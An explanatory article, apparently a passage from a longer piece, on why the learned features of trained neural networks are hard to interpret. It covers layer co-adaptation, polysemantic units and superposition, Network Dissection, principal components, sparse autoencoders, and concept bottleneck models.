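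Still, two separately trained networks learn different units, not just the same units in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues used a small connecting layer to join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units, the joined network lost less than about 10 percent in accuracy at most layers. When it could mix units freely, the loss was clearly smaller. Evidently, one network spreads over several units some of what the other keeps in a single unit. The nonlinearity prevents an engineer from freely re-mixing the units of a finished network, but training does not produce the same mix each time.

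Joint training also leaves a network free to vary in other ways. Braun and colleagues list changes to a ReLU network that don't affect any output, such as adding a unit with zero outgoing weights, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Even if the added unit detected bicycles perfectly, a person who found it would learn nothing about how the network classifies bicycles.

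Hidden activations can change even more if only the predicted labels, not the exact outputs, have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training digits, displayed as an image, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image.

### Splitting a trained network

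If training fits each layer to the layers above it, separating them should hurt the network's performance. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), to find out how general the features in each layer were. Engineers had by then begun to reuse the lower layers of ImageNet networks for other tasks.

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the lowest layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added layers with random weights on top, and trained the added layers on B. They repeated this for one to seven copied layers. If the rebuilt network did as well on B as a network trained on B from the start, the copied features were general.

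In the experiment's control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the network trained on B, discarded the rest, and trained new layers on B to replace them. With one or two copied layers, the rebuilt network matched the original's 62.5 percent accuracy. With three it did worse, and with four or five it did worst, even though the new layers only had to replace layers that had learned the same task. With six or seven, accuracy nearly returned to the original level.

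This drop is odd, because training had already found an excellent set of upper layers for the same features. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network contained "fragile co-adapted features", which training could find only while the layers changed together. The two-pixel calculation suggests how this can happen. Each feature is shaped by the particular weights above it during training. New random weights start from different values, and frozen features cannot adjust to them. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train too, the drop disappeared.

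Features in the lowest two layers transferred almost perfectly from A to B, but accuracy fell substantially from the fourth layer up. In layers three to five, most of the drop also appeared in the control, so it came from splitting co-adapted layers. In layers six and seven, the control had nearly recovered, so most of the drop came from features that suited the categories in A better than those in B. Transfer was even worse when A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones.

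However, when the layers copied from A continued training on B, the final network did better than one trained on B alone, by 1.6 percent on average. Features fitted to one task can evidently be a good starting point for another, even when the new task has plenty of images.

The evidence for co-adaptation was limited, though. Each run took nine and a half days on a graphics processor, so Yosinski and colleagues had only a few results per layer, all from one network design. Later work on other designs has found a weaker effect. In *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025) ran a similar test on ResNet-20, a network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The complete network classified 92.0 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy was 91.2 percent when they froze the first group of blocks and retrained the rest from random weights,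 and 91.5 percent when they froze the first two groups. The loss is real but small. The network, images and training method all differ from those in the 2014 study, so it is unclear which of them explains the weaker effect.

Ruan and colleagues also combined lower and upper layers from different moments in the same training run. Upper layers from the 300th pass through the data, combined with lower layers from any time after about the 150th, still classified more than 98 percent of the training images correctly. When the gap grew to several hundred passes, accuracy fell. So the features keep drifting after accuracy has settled, and the classifier still works after considerable, but not unlimited, drift.

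*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 performed about as well without some of its layers as the complete network. Together with the joined networks of Godfrey and colleagues, this suggests that the features in one layer rarely suit only one set of upper layers. A new set of upper layers, or a simple re-mixing of the features, often works nearly as well. Co-adaptation seems to affect the form in which a layer passes on information more than the information itself. Single units are still hard to interpret, because a person examining a unit sees the information in that form.

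### Fitting the last layers to the labels

Specialisation to the task depends on the loss function and is easier to demonstrate than co-adaptation. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions. They then froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier to the features from its last hidden layer for each of eight other image datasets.

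Of the nine losses, the standard one, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0 percent, but its features were generally the most useful for other tasks. A variant, cosine softmax, raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.9 percent, but a new classifier using its features identified car models correctly 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent for the standard loss. For breeds of cats and dogs, which are well represented in ImageNet, the gap was less than a percentage point. Squared error, the loss in the two-pixel example, gave 77.2 percent on ImageNet and only 15.3 percent on cars.

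Kornblith and colleagues traced the effect to how the features of each category cluster. Losses that improved ImageNet accuracy made the last layers' features more similar for images of the same category and less similar for images of different categories. This helps with the original labels but discards differences within a category that may matter for another task. The choice of loss made a consistent difference only in about the last third of the network. When they retrained the whole network on each new task, most of the differences between losses disappeared, and accuracy on cars was 91.3 percent with both cosine softmax and the standard loss.

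In *How Universal Are SAM2 Features?*, Khairi Atani, Harell and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost when features are adapted to one task and then to another. They used SAM2, a model trained to outline objects in images and video. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it, so the results bear on learned features in general more than on convolutional networks. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a small transformer, or "neck", to convert its features for a new task. They then froze that neck as well and trained a second one on its output for a different task.

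Every order of tasks made the second task worse than direct adaptation.

| Final task and measure | Adapted directly | After another task first |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 3.11 | 3.49 after pose; 3.37 after captioning |
| Body pose (precision, higher is better) | 66.9 | 58.1 after depth; 60.3 after captioning |
| Captioning (quality score, higher is better) | 109.3 | 104.7 after depth; 97.6 after pose |

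Khairi Atani and colleagues attribute the losses to information that the first neck discards. Their comparison lacks a control like Yosinski and colleagues', such as a second depth neck trained on the output of a first one, so some of the loss may come from passing the features through an extra frozen stage. The extra stage can't explain all of the loss, because captioning lost much more after a pose neck than after a depth neck.

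They also compared SAM2 with Hiera, the general-purpose encoder its developers had trained it from. SAM2's features were better for estimating depth, which is similar to finding the outlines of objects, but worse for body pose and captioning. A larger neck narrowed the gap in pose and captioning but did not close it.

Researchers can also study specialisation by applying principal component analysis to a network's activations instead of to pixels. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, took a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At each of its eight blocks, they computed the principal components of the activations, fitted simple classifiers to the first few, and found how many components a classifier needed to reach 90 percent of the best accuracy possible at that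 block.

In the second half of the network, the necessary components held only 20 to 40 percent of the variance, and in the last three blocks, two or three components were enough. By these late layers, training has rearranged the features so that the directions of greatest variance are the ones that separate the categories. In the two-pixel camera, by contrast, the component with the most variance was useless for the label. Earlier in the network, a linear classifier kept improving as Harley and colleagues added components with very little variance, so those components also held useful information.

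The result comes from one trained network, and 90 percent of the best accuracy is a lenient standard, though ten components were enough to match the full network from the fifth block on. The result also doesn't explain the 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the late layers that isn't needed to tell the categories apart to that standard.

### What training leaves in place

Some of the information that remains in the features is not in the labels. Parde and colleagues studied convolutional networks trained to recognise faces. From the networks' final features, linear classifiers could recover how far a face was turned to the side or tilted up or down, and whether the image was a still photograph or a video frame. The networks had not been trained to report any of this. Their task was to give the same answer for a person from any angle, so one would expect training to have removed viewpoint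 from the features, as it removed brightness in the two-pixel example.

In controlled experiments for *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with no correlation between the three properties. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one property, then tested whether a linear classifier could recover the other two from the upper layers. Training strengthened the target property and only partly suppressed the other two, which the classifier recovered less accurately than before training but still better than chance.

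Even when AlexNet was untrained, with random weights, a linear classifier could recover colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer. In a second set of images, which showed large letters made up of small letters, the classifier could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent by guessing. So a network does not have to learn to keep irrelevant information. Its random filters pass on a great deal of it, and the information stays unless training favours removing it.

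The two-pixel calculation had a single feature, so any weight on brightness went straight into the prediction and caused errors for training to correct. With many features, the classifier can give a feature a weight of zero, which makes the step for that feature zero too, or it can subtract one feature from another so that the irrelevant part cancels. In either case, brightness stays in the features without adding to the error, so training doesn't remove it.

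Joint training can leave even a useful property poorly represented. When Hermann and Lampinen made two properties predict the label equally well, the networks strengthened one much more than the other. They strengthened colour more than shape, and shape more than texture, which matched how easily each property could be recovered from the untrained networks. Sometimes the weaker property became harder to recover than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

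*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) found a similar pattern in networks trained to report the direction of a target surrounded by distractors. Information about irrelevant properties, such as the target's position and the distractors' direction, declined towards the deeper layers but did not vanish, and these properties still affected the model's responses.

A linear classifier can recover a property from a network's features even when the network does not use that property. In the re-mixed two-pixel network, adding the two features recovers the brightness exactly, but the output does not depend on it. Face networks may likewise retain viewpoint without using it, or their answers may depend on it for some people and some pictures. Finding out requires changing the property, in the image or in the features, and checking whether the answer changes.

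## Naming what the units of a trained network respond to

Plotting a unit's weights as an image works only for the first layer of a convolutional network. To find out what a deeper unit measures, researchers have to study its responses to images, which they can do in several ways.

### Reading a unit from pictures

A plot of a first-layer filter shows the pattern it responds to most, which can help researchers improve the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) plotted AlexNet's first-layer filters and saw very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them across the image in steps of two pixels instead of four. With these changes, a single network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 16.5 percent of images, compared with about 18 percent before.

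For deeper units, the simplest method is to run many images through the network and collect the ones that activate a unit most. Zeiler and Fergus collected the top nine. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, so a person looking at them could not have named the unit. Zeiler and Fergus then traced each activation back to the pixels:

1. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
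2. Undo the pooling. Their network keeps the largest value in each block, so the program records where that value came from and puts it back there.
3. Replace any negative values with zero, as ReLU does.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the patch that the filter covered.
5. Repeat for each layer below until only pixels remain.

The resulting pictures showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background.

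To check the method, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the original images. A unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the part shown in the traced picture. But each traced picture accounts for only one activation in one image, because the positions recorded in step 2 differ from image to image. Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledged that the method does not show the joint activity of a layer.

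Looking only at the images that activate a filter most causes a different problem. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if the top ten images all show cats, they still don't show how the filter responds to other cats. A true cat detector would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect, and that its lower activations come from different inputs. A name that fits the top nine images can therefore be wrong about most of what the unit does.

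Researchers can also synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit instead of searching for one. They start from a random image, calculate how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and adjust the pixels to increase the activation. The calculation is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the synthesised image gives no information about how much an image could vary and still activate the unit.

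The researchers' choices also affect how the image looks. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, synthesised images to reproduce chosen patterns of activity in a layer. When they adjusted the pixels directly, the images resembled noise. They got clearer images by building each one from waves of different frequencies and applying small random distortions at every step.

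*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested how well people can interpret images synthesised for units in AlexNet. People judged that the images for output units looked like familiar objects 71.2 percent of the time. Output units are the easy cases because training assigns each one a category, yet the method still failed more than a quarter of the time. Few hidden units gave interpretable images. Units with clear images did not always respond selectively to the object shown.

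### Matching units to a list of concepts

All of these methods rely on a person to look at pictures and think of a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures, in most cases pixel by pixel. A program then scores every unit against every concept:

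1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
2. In each image, mark the region where the unit exceeds that level.
3. Divide the area where this region overlaps the concept by the total area that either of them covers, with both areas summed over the images.
4. If the highest score for any concept is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

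A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, they can reach it with less than 8 percent of each overlapping. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank against one another. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to determining what a particular unit does.

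They also compared the names with human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that other people agreed with. For those units, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because the list had few concepts suited to simple patterns. Sometimes the two names differed even though both fit the images that activated the unit most. For example, the program named one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines", which would lead us to expect that the unit also responds to window blinds.

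A unit that responds to an understandable concept gets a low score if nobody labelled that concept. The scores used to evaluate names can also be unreliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen et al. (2025) found that many commonly used scores stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels.

Despite these weaknesses, Network Dissection gave evidence that the units of a trained network are not arbitrary mixtures of features. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the features in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new feature a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching feature fell by 80 percent, even though the rotation discards no information and a later layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop for AlexNets trained on two other image collections.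 Joint training therefore makes units much easier to name than random mixtures of the same features, although no term in the loss rewards units that people can name.

### Why one picture cannot describe a deep unit

The two-pixel camera illustrates how a nonlinearity affects the interpretation of a unit. Suppose the first layer has two ReLU units, one computing left minus right and the other right minus left, and a unit in the next layer adds their outputs. At least one of those outputs is always zero, so the sum is the size of the difference between the pixels, whichever is brighter.

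| Picture (left, right) | Left minus right, after ReLU | Right minus left, after ReLU | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9, 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 13, 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the left pixel by 1 raises the second-layer unit from 2 to 3 in the first picture and lowers it from 2 to 1 in the second. The same change in a pixel always has the same effect on a principal component, but its effect on this unit depends on the rest of the picture, so no single set of pixel weights describes the unit. The left pixel's average effect over the first two pictures is zero, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the unit does not respond to that pixel.

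A synthesised image would also mislead, because it would show either a bright left pixel or a bright right pixel, depending on the random image it started from. This unit is still easy to describe as "contrast in either direction", but it combines only two ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given picture, and a deep unit is a weighted sum of pixels only while the pattern of on and off ReLUs stays the same. Ten ReLUs allow up to 1,024 patterns, each with its own weights, and a unit in the upper layers of AlexNet depends on many thousands of ReLUs.

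### Two units that share three concepts

Even a unit with simple inputs can be hard to name if it responds to unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. It can do this if the concepts rarely occur together.

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the network must detect wheels, dogs and lettering. A wheel raises A by 1, a dog raises B by 1, and lettering raises both by 1. Three units in the next layer recover the concepts by computing A − B for wheels, B − A for dogs and A + B − 1 for lettering, and applying ReLU to each result.

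| Picture contains | A | B | Wheel unit | Dog unit | Lettering unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lettering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a wheel and lettering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a wheel and a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme fails when a wheel and a dog appear in the same picture. The network then detects lettering that isn't there and misses both the wheel and the dog. If each concept appears independently in 1 percent of pictures, this happens in about one picture in 10,000. Training might well produce the scheme anyway, because the error is rare and the scheme uses one fewer unit.

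Unit A is hard to name because it responds equally to wheels and to lettering, which are unrelated. The pictures that activate it most contain both, so the top nine images might all show delivery vans with a company name on the side. The name "delivery van" would fit those nine images but almost nothing else that activates the unit. No single unit in this layer represents lettering. It is represented only when units A and B are active together, so a person who examined them separately would never find it.

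A unit can also respond to several things without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes networks in which each concept has its own direction, at right angles to the others, but the directions do not line up with single units. The re-mixed two-pixel network was like this, with brightness and contrast spread over two features. To someone examining a unit, the result looks the same as superposition, but here a rotation would separate the concepts. When three concepts are in superposition across two units, no rotation can give each concept its own unit.

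### Cats, cars and V shapes

The best-known polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. The unit responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers long treated it as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same unit.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote some of the early research on this network and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the unit detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. This is better evidence than a set of top images because the new name fits pictures that resemble neither cats nor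 cars.

In an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata describes polysemanticity as often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". A unit may seem to have several meanings because the tools are poor, because nobody has found the right description, or because the network learned badly. It may also have started with one meaning and acquired related ones during training. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and suggests trying to describe a unit without groups of nouns.

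He estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 percent of that model's neurons, but the methods and standards have changed since then, so the difference is not a simple measure of progress. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, gives about 90 percent, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

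Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubted that naming individual neurons could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. His first objection is hard to dismiss, since a vague enough description will cover any set of images. "V shape" is a better name than most because it excludes many images. Names for other units can be tested by giving people only the name and asking them to predict which new images will activate the unit.

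If Cammarata is right about the cat-and-car unit, it is still a good example of why learned features are hard to interpret. People look for objects in photographs, and a list of labelled objects, parts and textures has no natural category for a shape that a fox shares with a pool table. Researchers took years to see what the images that activate the unit had in common.

### Concepts spread over many units

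Agrawal and colleagues measured how widely a network spreads information about a category across its filters. They tested each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as a detector for 20 kinds of object. Only a few kinds, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to being a dedicated detector.

For each kind of object, they then ranked the filters by their weights in a linear classifier and fitted new classifiers to the top one, two, three and so on. For people, one filter gave half the performance of the full set, and 15 gave 90 percent. Most kinds of object needed at least 30 or 40 filters to reach 90 percent, and cows and sofas needed about 100. The ranking method may not find the smallest possible set, so fewer filters might be enough. Still, explaining how the network recognises a cow would require interpreting dozens of filters and how the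 classifier combines them.

Most of the information useful for classifying whole images was in which units were active rather than how strongly. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, the classifier's precision fell from 65.6 to 60.8 percent in the last convolutional layer and from 71.7 to 71.5 percent in the layer above. About 28 percent of the activations in the last convolutional layer were above zero, whereas Network Dissection considers only the top 0.5 percent and a set of nine images covers far fewer. The classifier evidently relies on weak activations, even though they are hard to interpret.

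### Principal components of a network's activations

If information is spread over many units, directions that combine units might be easier to interpret than the units themselves. Principal component analysis of the activations is an obvious way to choose such directions.

In their 2020 study, Dey and colleagues first tested principal and independent component analysis on a layer whose properties they already knew. They built 28 edge filters that differed only in the angle of the edge, how finely the stripes repeat, and which side of the edge is dark. Principal component analysis recovered the last two properties but missed the angle, even with six components. Independent component analysis recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that principal component analysis missed the angle because it requires its components to be at right angles to each other. In the first layer of InceptionV1,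 they found five of the seven properties they expected with 16 principal components, and all seven with 16 independent components. However, they judged the pictures themselves, and they warned that people tend to notice the properties they expect.

In a later study by the same group, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested other people and compared principal components with single neurons. They collected activations from every layer of a trained AlexNet and computed their principal components. For each component and each neuron, they prepared a row of images showing what changes as its value increases, and a copy of that row in random order. The 22 participants saw both versions and had to pick the one with a coherent transition from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time.

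On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The advantage was greatest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below. People must see an orderly change before they can name it, and the task tested only whether they could see it. A row might change smoothly in a way that nobody could put into words.

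Dey and colleagues also compared how much of a layer's activity components and neurons account for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80 percent of the variance, while the same share takes 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons. Some gap was inevitable because components are chosen to maximise the variance they account for, but a gap this large means that the neurons in this layer are heavily correlated, so most of the activity varies along a small number of shared directions. Variance does not show what the network uses, so Dey and colleagues also removed components and neurons in order of variance and measured ImageNet accuracy. In most layers, accuracy fell further when they removed components than when they removed neurons.

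These results seem to conflict with the rotation test, in which mixing the units made them harder to name. Part of the explanation is that Bau and colleagues mixed units at random, while principal component analysis finds directions along which many units vary together. The tests also measure different things, since a unit can match a labelled object in its top half percent of activations and still show no orderly change over the rest of its range.

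The comparison between units and principal components is relevant to joint training because both come from the same trained network at the same depth, and only the rule for choosing directions differs. Part of the difficulty of interpreting units therefore comes from the habit of examining them one at a time. But these components are weighted sums of deep features, so even a component whose most strongly activating images clearly have something in common keeps all the nonlinearity of the layers below it.

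### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are units. For the two units that share three concepts, it returns at most two components, so at least one concept has no component of its own. Sparse autoencoders do not have this limit, and many researchers have used them to look for concepts in superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained, without labels, on the activations of a larger one. It takes a layer's list of activations *a* and computes a longer list of codes, *z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*), where *E* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. It then approximates the activations as *Dz*. The columns of *D* are called dictionary entries, and each is a direction in the space of activations. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations while keeping most codes at zero, so the autoencoder represents each image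 with a few entries.

In the example, a good dictionary would have three entries: (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for dogs and (1, 1) for lettering. The wheel and dog entries together could also rebuild the activations for lettering, but that takes two codes instead of one, so the preference for few codes favours the lettering entry. For the same reason, the autoencoder would describe a picture of a wheel and a dog as lettering, as the network does, since the activations are the same in both cases.

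*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. Researchers had already found units there that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found curve detectors for some of the missing angles, and split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. The result is encouraging because researchers already had a definite idea of what was missing. But early layers are the easiest to interpret, so success there is only weak evidence that the method works on later layers.

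However, a sparse autoencoder is also a learned network, and it shares some problems with the network it is meant to explain. Its encoder and dictionary train together from random weights, and two runs on the same activations often produce substantially different dictionaries. If only one of the runs yields an entry for dogs' ears, it is unclear whether the entry reflects a feature of the image classifier or is an artifact of that run.

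*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a common way to measure the problem. A program matches each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other that points in the most similar direction, then averages the similarities over all the matches. A score of 1 means every entry has an exact counterpart.

High scores can also be misleading. Archetypal autoencoders, which restrict what the dictionary entries can be, had seemed much more stable than ordinary ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the apparent gain to researchers having started every archetypal run from the same dictionary. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their similarity afterwards could not show that the restriction had made them stable.

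*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and, as a baseline, on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. With the trained model, many features reappeared from run to run, and a smaller group did not. With the random copy, a much smaller share reappeared, yet its features could still be given plausible explanations. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Reappearing in a second run is better evidence but not proof, since principal components also reappear in fresh samples whether or not they match a real cause.

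Some of the instability comes from the way autoencoders compute their codes. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the single pass through the encoder with a separate search for the best few codes for each input. In 16 artificial settings with a known dictionary, the new method recovered the dictionary almost perfectly. In four settings with real vision and language models, dictionaries from different runs agreed 17.6 percent better, and codes 35.9 percent better, than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

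Dictionary entries still need names, which people usually choose by looking at the inputs that activate an entry most. Even a stable entry can be misnamed in the same way as a single unit. Cammarata prefers to study a network's own units without first trying to untangle them, partly because the network computes with those units. A dictionary entry is a researcher's reconstruction, and if the dictionary doesn't rebuild the activations exactly, it leaves part of the network's behaviour unexplained.

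## Separate and joint training compared on the same concepts

A comparison should keep the network and the intended meaning of its features the same, and vary only whether the classifier's errors can change those features. This would separate the effect of joint training from the effects of depth, size and nonlinearity. Experiments on concept bottleneck models come closest to this.

A concept bottleneck model is a network in which each unit in one layer is assigned a concept, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". People label the training images with these concepts as well as with the final answer. The lower part of the network computes a score for each concept, and the classifier receives only those scores.

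### Three ways to train the same network

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train such a network. As before, *x* is an image, *y* its label and *f* the classifier. The features *g* computes are now the concept scores, and *c* denotes the true concepts. The loss *L*ᴄ measures the error in the concepts, and *L*ʏ measures the error in the label.

- Independent training: choose *g* to minimise the sum of *L*ᴄ(*g*(*x*), *c*). Separately, choose *f* to minimise the sum of *L*ʏ(*f*(*c*), *y*).
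- Sequential training: choose *g* in the same way and freeze it. Then choose *f* to minimise the sum of *L*ʏ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- Joint training: choose *f* and *g* together to minimise the sum of *L*ʏ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*ᴄ(*g*(*x*), *c*).

The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives the concepts. When λ is zero, joint training becomes ordinary training from the label alone, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

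In independent training, the classifier learns from the true concepts, so it can neither influence the network's concept scores nor adapt to their mistakes. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that the classifier therefore receives a different kind of input in use than it did in training. Sequential training removes this mismatch. The classifier can learn to rely less on a concept that the network often gets wrong, but it still cannot change the scores, as it can under joint training.

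How far the scores move depends on λ. Suppose two knee X-rays have the same value, 1, for their only concept, the size of a bone spur, but their severity grades are 3 and 1. The classifier multiplies the score by 2. Given the true concept, it predicts a grade of 2 for both, which is the best compromise. With squared errors, the joint loss for an X-ray with score *s* is (*y* − 2*s*)² + λ(1 − *s*)², which is lowest at *s* = (2*y* + λ)/(4 + λ). If the classifier's weight stays at 2 and the network is flexible enough to give each X-ray its own score, training leads to these values:

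| λ | Scores (true value 1 for both) | Predicted grades (correct: 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 and 0.98 | 2.04 and 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.40 and 0.60 | 2.80 and 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 3.00 and 1.00 |

With λ = 1, both scores still round to the correct value, but the difference between them also shows which knee is worse. Researchers call it leakage when a learned concept score contains information beyond the concept in its name. If a person corrects both scores to exactly 1, both predictions return to 2, and the error in each rises from 0.2 to 1.

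Leakage lowers the loss here because the concept does not determine the grade. If both X-rays had a grade of 2, a score of 1 for each would minimize both parts of the loss, and training would not move the scores away from 1.

### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second was to identify 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. As a control, they trained a standard network with the same layers on the final label alone.

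| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |

(The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3.)

On birds, separate training lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. On X-rays, joint training did no better than sequential training, and both did better than the standard network. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network's accuracy.

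Joint training also produced concept scores about as accurate as those from separate training. Its concept error was slightly lower on birds and slightly higher on X-rays.

The standard network has no named units, so Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to its activations to recover the concepts. The probes did much worse than any of the bottleneck models. The standard network's lack of concept labels explains the gap better than joint training does, since the jointly trained bottleneck model predicted the concepts about as well as the other two. In the bottleneck models, those labels influenced every layer up to the concept scores, whereas a probe can only combine features that the network learned from the final label. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe would not show how to change one concept in the network without disturbing the others.

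The experiment isolates a narrower difference than the term "joint training" suggests. Sequential and joint training differ only in whether the final label influences *g*. Under all three schemes, *g* is a deep network whose layers are trained together, and the units below the concept layer have no names.

The bird models also differ in their classifiers' inputs. The independent classifier learns from yes-or-no concepts, while the sequential and joint classifiers receive logits, which are unbounded scores that a further step would turn into probabilities. When Koh and colleagues gave the joint classifier probabilities instead, its error rate rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent, so some of its accuracy came from using logits.

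The bird labels also have weaknesses. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used this collection, although its concept labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. They warn that tests on such data can make it hard to tell a model's faults from faults in the labels.

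### Correcting a concept by hand

The classifier receives only the concept scores, so a person who spots a wrong score can correct it and recompute the prediction. Such corrections are useful in practice and also test whether the classifier uses a score as its name suggests.

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values from the dataset. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but better once all ten concepts were correct. This is to be expected, since its classifier had trained on true concepts.

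However, a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 made slightly worse predictions when it received the true concepts. Its classifier had come to depend on scores that no longer matched their names, as in the last row of the two-X-ray example. (The joint bird model in the table also used λ = 0.01 and still predicted the concepts well. The same λ can have different effects in different tasks, because the two losses are on different scales.)

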